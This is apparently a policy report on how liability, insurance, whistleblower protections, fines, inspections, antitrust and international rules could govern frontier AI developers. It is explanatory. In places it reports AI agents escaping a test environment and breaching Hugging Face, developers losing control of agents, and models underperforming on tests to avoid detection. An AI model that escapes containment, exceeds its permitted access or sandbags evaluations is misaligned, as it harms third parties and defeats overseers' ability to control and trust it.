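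LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief officials and the public about the breach. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's more plausible.

On 4 August, a federal appeals court ruled that when a customer sends Perplexity's AI agent to shop on Amazon, the customer accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling protects developers whose customers misuse their agents. It probably helps OpenAI much less, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had sent them.

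The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a victim could plausibly argue that OpenAI was reckless when it switched off safeguards and left a route to the internet. But under the provision they cite, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and someone must still have accessed the computer intentionally. They also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 1991. His self-copying program spread further than he expected, but he had meant it to enter other people's computers. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI carries out the intrusion. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in British law too, because the relevant act dates from 1990 and may not cover the reckless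 release of a harmful system.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided the problem of intent by suing under other laws. His suit of 16 November accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of any gains, and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

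The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted eighty losses of control at $2,500 each, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. If it instead counted a million misled Californians, OpenAI would owe $2.5 billion. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major developer, and EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

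In a suit it brought in June, Florida asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If granted, the injunction would create a small licensing system that the court lacks the staff to run.

It is too early to say whether these suits will change conduct. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring before either California suit began. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to lower a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Such records would help an auditor, but a company can document its reasons carefully and still run the same test.

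### Why liability fails for catastrophes

A company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the company can pay at most $100 billion, it faces a tenth of the loss. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of the disaster each year and a precaution would halve it. The precaution prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year but saves the company only $500 million, so a company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $1 billion a year on it. It would also have no financial reason to prefer a $200 billion disaster to a $10 trillion one, since either would ruin it.

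Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover 13 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss. The company has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that more safety testing could weaken the company's competitive position. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid the danger, but they do nothing for anyone else.

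Proof is another obstacle. If a criminal used stolen or openly published weights to attack a power grid, victims would have to trace the attack to a particular model and then persuade a court that its developer was also responsible. Lawsuits are also no remedy for human extinction, since no one would be left to bring them.

### Compulsory insurance

One option is to require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. The insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would have reason to inspect the company and charge more for poor security.

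Texas tried a version of this with oil and gas producers, many of them small firms that could abandon a polluting well and declare bankruptcy. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a rule that made producers post a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank to cover the clean-up. Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual permits, so they came under the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. About 5 per cent of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent, and pollution fell sharply. The largest fifth, which could already pay for their damage, carried on as before.

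This is strong evidence that firms take more care when they can't avoid paying for the damage they cause. But insurers can estimate the cost of cleaning up a well more confidently than anyone can estimate the cost of the damage a rogue AI model might do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that insurers may lack both the expertise and the money to cover such losses.

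Many insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers sell cover for narrower failures, such as a chatbot's mistakes. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, which is 0.03 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss, though one of the newspaper's sources thought OpenAI had much less cover than that.

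Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can survive one customer's large loss, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of their customers on the same day.

### Damages for near misses and a state backstop

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts should make the developer pay extra damages for the risk it took. Suppose one in 1,000 such incidents becomes a trillion-dollar disaster, and victims could never collect $900 billion of that. Adding $900 million to the damages for each small incident would make the developer face the full expected cost.

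The sum depends on the share of incidents that end in disaster, which nobody knows. If it is only one in 100,000, the right addition is $9 million. American courts would also resist, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. An incident that did $2 million of damage could therefore add about $18 million in punitive damages. Penalties large enough to work would also give a developer a strong motive to hide its near misses, which would work against incident reporting unless the penalty for concealment were even larger.

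Nuclear power offers a third model, which Cristian Trout (2024) recommends for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. An American reactor operator must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

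Making companies pay for one another's accidents gives them a reason to watch one another, and frontier developers are better placed than the public to notice a careless rival. The American nuclear insurance system works this way, but its weakness is that it caps payouts. The clean-up and compensation after the Fukushima accident in Japan cost about ten times what the American system could pay. A government that promises to cover an AI developer's largest losses removes some of the developer's reason to avoid them, unless it charges for the promise or requires safety measures in return. Liability therefore needs the support of direct rules for the largest disasters.

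Liability may also lead to precautions that achieve nothing. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the US military's health system. Soldiers treated in military hospitals can't sue for negligent care, while their families can. Hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatient care when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. If it is right, the threat of lawsuits led doctors to provide more care without making patients healthier.

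### What the law protects employees for saying

Lawsuits and insurance premiums depend on somebody finding out what happened inside the company, and an employee may be able to reveal more than the company will. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, the company sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to his complaint.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
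|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| RAISE (New York) | Nobody; it has no whistleblower clause | Not applicable |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
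| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for such a report, or from using a contract to prevent one. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors at least quarterly.

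SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It does not cover contractors or an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger. California's general law would protect that engineer for reporting a crime to the authorities, but not for reporting a danger that is not a crime. SB 53 also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. It would not protect an OpenAI employee who confided in Apollo Research's assessors or a journalist.

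An employee who had objected when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July could not have been sure of legal protection. No law forbade the company to restart them. SB 53 would have protected the objection only if there was good reason to see a specific danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and if the employee's job involved managing such risks. The breach that followed did far less harm than that. People who depend on their salaries do not usually risk their jobs when their protection is this uncertain.

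Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

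The omission from RAISE matters less than it appears, because New York's general law already covers reports of dangers even when no rule has been broken. In Europe, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The directive also protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI employees across the United States who report lawbreaking or dangers to public safety.

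### Who exposes wrongdoing, and whether rewards help

The best-known evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the federal securities regulator (7 per cent). Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result.

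Financial rewards led more employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive up to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. This mostly affects healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous suits. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also counts only frauds that somebody discovered.

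SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and a share of its fines would tempt few people. Thirty per cent of its maximum $1 million penalty is $300,000, less than many researchers at frontier AI companies earn in a year. The EU also pays whistleblowers nothing, although a tenth of its maximum fine on a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $150 million.

Anthropic's share sale may unintentionally create a larger incentive for whistleblowers. The federal securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million, and it is illegal to mislead investors about anything important, including safety. An employee who could show that the prospectus misdescribed Anthropic's precautions might qualify for an award. An employee who thought the precautions were far too weak would not qualify if the prospectus described them accurately.

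## Enforcing rules on developers and countries that compete

Officials may learn from a location check or a cloud company's records that a developer broke a rule. But whether developers obey the rule depends on what they gain by breaking it and what they expect to lose.

### Why each developer cuts precautions

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each must decide whether to take costly precautions, such as waiting for outside testers to finish. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars. The numbers are invented, and the rival would earn the same in the same position.

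| | Rival takes precautions | Rival cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 10 | 3 |
| Developer cuts them | 12 | 6 |

If the rival is careful, the developer earns 12 instead of 10 by cutting precautions, because it reaches customers first. If the rival cuts precautions, the developer earns 6 instead of 3 by cutting them too. Each developer earns more by cutting precautions, whatever the other does, so both cut them and earn 6 each, although both would earn 10 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

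A fine lowers the numbers in the bottom row by its expected value, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance that officials detect and prove the violation. An expected fine of $4 billion reduces the bottom row to 8 and 2, so a developer does better by taking precautions in both cases. If officials detect and prove half of all violations, the actual fine has to be $8 billion.

An expected fine of $2.5 billion lowers the payoffs in the bottom row to 9.5 and 3.5. A developer now does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful (10 against 9.5), but it still does better by cutting corners if it expects its rival to cut them too (3.5 against 3). A moderate fine can therefore work, but only if each company can see that the others are complying.

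### What formal models of AI races find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad to them as a disaster.

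If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the *n* teams chooses

safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Take μ = 1, so that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. With full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent, and halving their enmity lowers it to 60 per cent.

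The model's most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can raise the risk. If μ is 2 and two teams are fully hostile, the risk is zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know both. A leader takes more risks when it can see a rival close behind. This suggests that laws that make companies publish what their AI models can do could increase risk. But the model doesn't cover information about whether rivals are keeping their precautions, which a moderate fine depends on. A law could require companies to publish their precautions in detail and report the abilities of unreleased models to officials in confidence.

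*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates. In the model, companies that race make the transition in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A rule limiting the share of compute that every company spends on research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

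In Gan's model, if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Making every company spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, instead of 5 per cent, still leaves a risk of 54 per cent if they remain free to race. The White House accord does not slow the race in the model either, because it requires audits but does not limit speed. These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 per cent, the model could not reproduce the racing it assumes.

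*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds that, beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Whether fear of a catastrophe would stop a race depends on the model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hurt the loser as much as the winner and so cancels out when a company compares winning with losing. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high risk does rule out racing. The cancelling argument is most convincing for a company that thinks somebody will build the dangerous system whatever the company does. An executive who thinks restraint would lower the danger has a reason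 to slow down even without a fine.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, increasing the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference to their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but that result was less consistent. The behaviour of players in a short game is weak evidence about companies, though it does fit the case of the moderate fine.

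### Whether the fines are large enough

Suppose a required test would delay a company's new model by a week and cost it a week's sales. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, that is about $1 billion. The maximum fines come from California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

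| Law | Maximum fine | Most this company could pay for one violation | Expected fine at a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| RAISE | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

None of these fines would make waiting worthwhile. The EU's would if the chance of detection rose above 67 per cent, but California's would be too small even if detection were certain, because the company would still save about 1,000 times as much as it paid. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that SB 53's maximum fine had fallen from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums had fallen from $10 million and $30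 million. The larger fines that legislators had considered would also have been too small to make waiting worthwhile.

The example probably overstates the cost of waiting, because the company can keep selling its older models and some customers will buy the new one a week later. If the delay cost only $200 million in profit, the EU's fine would deter the company at a 13 per cent chance of detection, but the two state fines still would not. But a company that loses its lead may lose customers for much longer than a week.

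A company may also fear for its reputation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company gains by complying if compliance costs less than the chance of a penalty multiplied by the sum of the fine and the loss of reputation. In the original example, the damage to the company's reputation would have to be about $2 billion for SB 53 to deter it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes the even stronger assumption that a team caught ignoring safety earns nothing from the market. Business customers might well abandon an agent that damages their own systems, but they have less reason to punish a developer for skipping a test.

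*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies its condition for compliance to India's data protection law, under which the maximum fine is 25 times the book's illustrative cost of complying. If a penalty also does some harm to a company's reputation, even a 3 per cent chance of being penalised is enough to make the company comply. India therefore mainly needs a regulator able to detect violations, while California first needs larger fines.

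There has been little formal enforcement so far. RAISE is not yet in force, and California's November suit against OpenAI relies on nuisance and consumer protection law, not SB 53. In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. No fine under those rules or SB 53 seems to have become public.

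Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the requests include a question about whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If it does, the expected fine for a careless test is zero, however high the maximum fine is.

### Whether inspections would help

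Before enforcement began, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (report described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts, though most of them have full-time jobs elsewhere. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*).

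More inspectors would be worth the cost for the EU. A hundred inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. If they raised the chance of detection from 40 to 70 per cent, the expected fine for the company in the example would rise from $600 million to $1.05 billion, enough to make it wait. In California, the same increase in detection would add $300,000 to the expected fine for a violation, about one inspector's annual pay.

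The best evidence that inspections change conduct comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove companies out of business.

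A Department of Labor review rates this evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the agency's lottery and picked the comparison group themselves. The same team later studied a federal programme that ran a true lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries at inspected workplaces by about 4 per cent, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The federal estimate is more reliable because of the lottery and the larger sample, so the effect of inspections is probably real but small. Inspections were still cheap, costing the agency about $3,400 each and preventing roughly 0.8 serious injuries per inspection.

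In the 2012 study, Levine and colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims instead of companies' own logs, because inspectors often make companies record more of their injuries. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after regulators fined a few of them for poor records. Reports of AI incidents may also jump after the first fine for hiding one, even if the models have become no more dangerous.

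No government could run such a study on AI, because there are only about six large developers and 13,251 workplaces were barely enough to detect a 4 per cent improvement. But a regulator with six companies could inspect them all instead of choosing by lottery. It could keep 20 inspectors at each for about $36 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the one company in the example. Random choice would still be useful inside a company, because staff who don't know which test records or computer logs the inspectors will ask for have to keep all of them in order. The inspectors' main difficulty would be knowing what to look for, since a model that performs below its ability in tests is harder to spot than an unguarded machine.

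### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks already make a developer's precautions depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, and Anthropic promises to do more if it can be confident that others will too. Such conditions are reasonable in the game with a moderate fine, because a developer does better by being careful only if its rival is careful too.

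The danger is that a company wrongly concludes a rival has cut its precautions and lowers its own safeguards in response, which would give the others a real reason to lower theirs. If six companies each watch the other five, they make 30 separate judgements. If each judgement has a 1 per cent chance per year of being a false alarm, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. OpenAI has to confirm the facts before it uses the clause that lets it lower its safeguards, but it does the confirming itself.

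SB 53 doesn't stop a company from relaxing its precautions in response to a rival if the company's framework has a clause allowing this, because using the clause still counts as following the framework. A law could instead set minimum precautions that no such clause can lower, and let a company relax anything above them only after a regulator has confirmed what the rival did. The regulator could then act against the rival before the company relaxes its precautions.

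### Antitrust law

The companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing that neither will cut precautions, but American courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back their products. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

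On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks hard to win, because companies that say similar things have not necessarily agreed on anything. But the suit may make the companies' lawyers nervous about any discussion of the pace of AI development.

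Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since they could have different kinds of work in mind. Companies can probably share a newly discovered flaw without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay their next models by three months would directly limit what customers can buy.

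Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) consulted for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter deals on prices or wages, which is a good reason to be wary of one. With guidance, the Justice Department can tell companies which agreements it would not challenge, but private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, can still sue for three times their losses.

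A binding government rule avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby for a law together. The race models also suggest mergers as a remedy, which antitrust officials would like even less. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Mergers would leave fewer companies racing, but each would have more power over customers and governments.

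### Federal preemption of state laws

Only Congress can set one binding rule for the whole American industry, but doing so may override state laws. CSIS describes a sustained federal campaign against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with rules it considered burdensome. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on such laws in 2025 but dropped it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and RAISE stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

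*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws. In return, it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had published no text. In the House, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

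Whether this would be a good trade depends on the federal law. Giving up fines of $1 million to $3 million would barely weaken deterrence, and a power to block models is far more valuable. But the states would lose Illinois's compulsory audits and California's protection for whistleblowers unless Congress replaced them. If a federal law only copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, developers would have no new duties and California could not adopt the shutdown power that Newsom's advisers recommended.

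Companies complain that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. The complaint is fair for AI law in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects, but it is weaker for frontier models, because CSIS found that the state laws on them have much the same core. CSIS also thinks the states are useful for testing rules. Congress can see from them that a requirement to publish a framework can pass, and it will soon see how compulsory audits work in Illinois.

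### China's rules

Opponents of American AI rules often say the rules would help China. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

China does regulate its own developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to complete a security assessment and register with the government. In this respect China is stricter than the United States. But the Chinese rules focus on political and social content and do not apply to a model that a company never offers to the public. An escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment would largely fall outside them.

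China may be moving towards rules on catastrophic risk. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet (LessWrong, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). No Chinese official has to act on the essay, but it suggests that the country's leadership has heard of the danger.

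On 16 October China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

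These controls would slow the spread of Chinese technology but not its development, so they would give an American company worried about a Chinese rival no more reason to wait. The controls could matter more for open-weight models. The draft exempts technology already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. If that means new releases of restricted models need a licence, Chinese officials could stop a dangerous model before anybody downloads it, which the American testing framework is not designed to do.

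### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American ones by some months, which limits what any American licence can achieve. If the Commerce Secretary blocked an American model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a Chinese developer might publish the weights of an equally capable model about seven months later, if the lag matched the average that Epoch AI measured. The delay would still be useful if laboratories and software companies used it to prepare.

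The EU's duties apply to open-weight models with systemic risk. The EU can fine a foreign developer that offers one in Europe, but collecting the fine from a company with no European business would be difficult. Governments have more power over the companies that host downloads and rent out chips. They could require those companies to remove a dangerous model, which would stop casual users but not a determined group that already had a copy.

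Open publication could also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every company published its capabilities discoveries immediately, none could get ahead by racing, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by a misaligned AI, so it omits criminal misuse of an aligned one, the danger for which open weights matter most.

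### Prospects for an agreement with China

The United States and China face the same dilemma as the two developers, but no court can fine them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder. It warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival would be worse.

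The United States and China would struggle to agree on terms even with goodwill on both sides. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Freezing both countries at their current levels would leave China permanently behind, while setting the same ceiling for both would give up most of the American lead. Each side would also want proof that the other was complying, and nobody can yet prove compliance with a limit on training.

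Narrower agreements are more realistic. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification, but neither country gains much by breaking it. They would also gain little by breaking a promise to warn each other when a model escapes and attacks systems in the other country. Giving the warning would cause the country whose model escaped some embarrassment, but it would also lower the risk that the other country mistook the attack for a deliberate one and retaliated.
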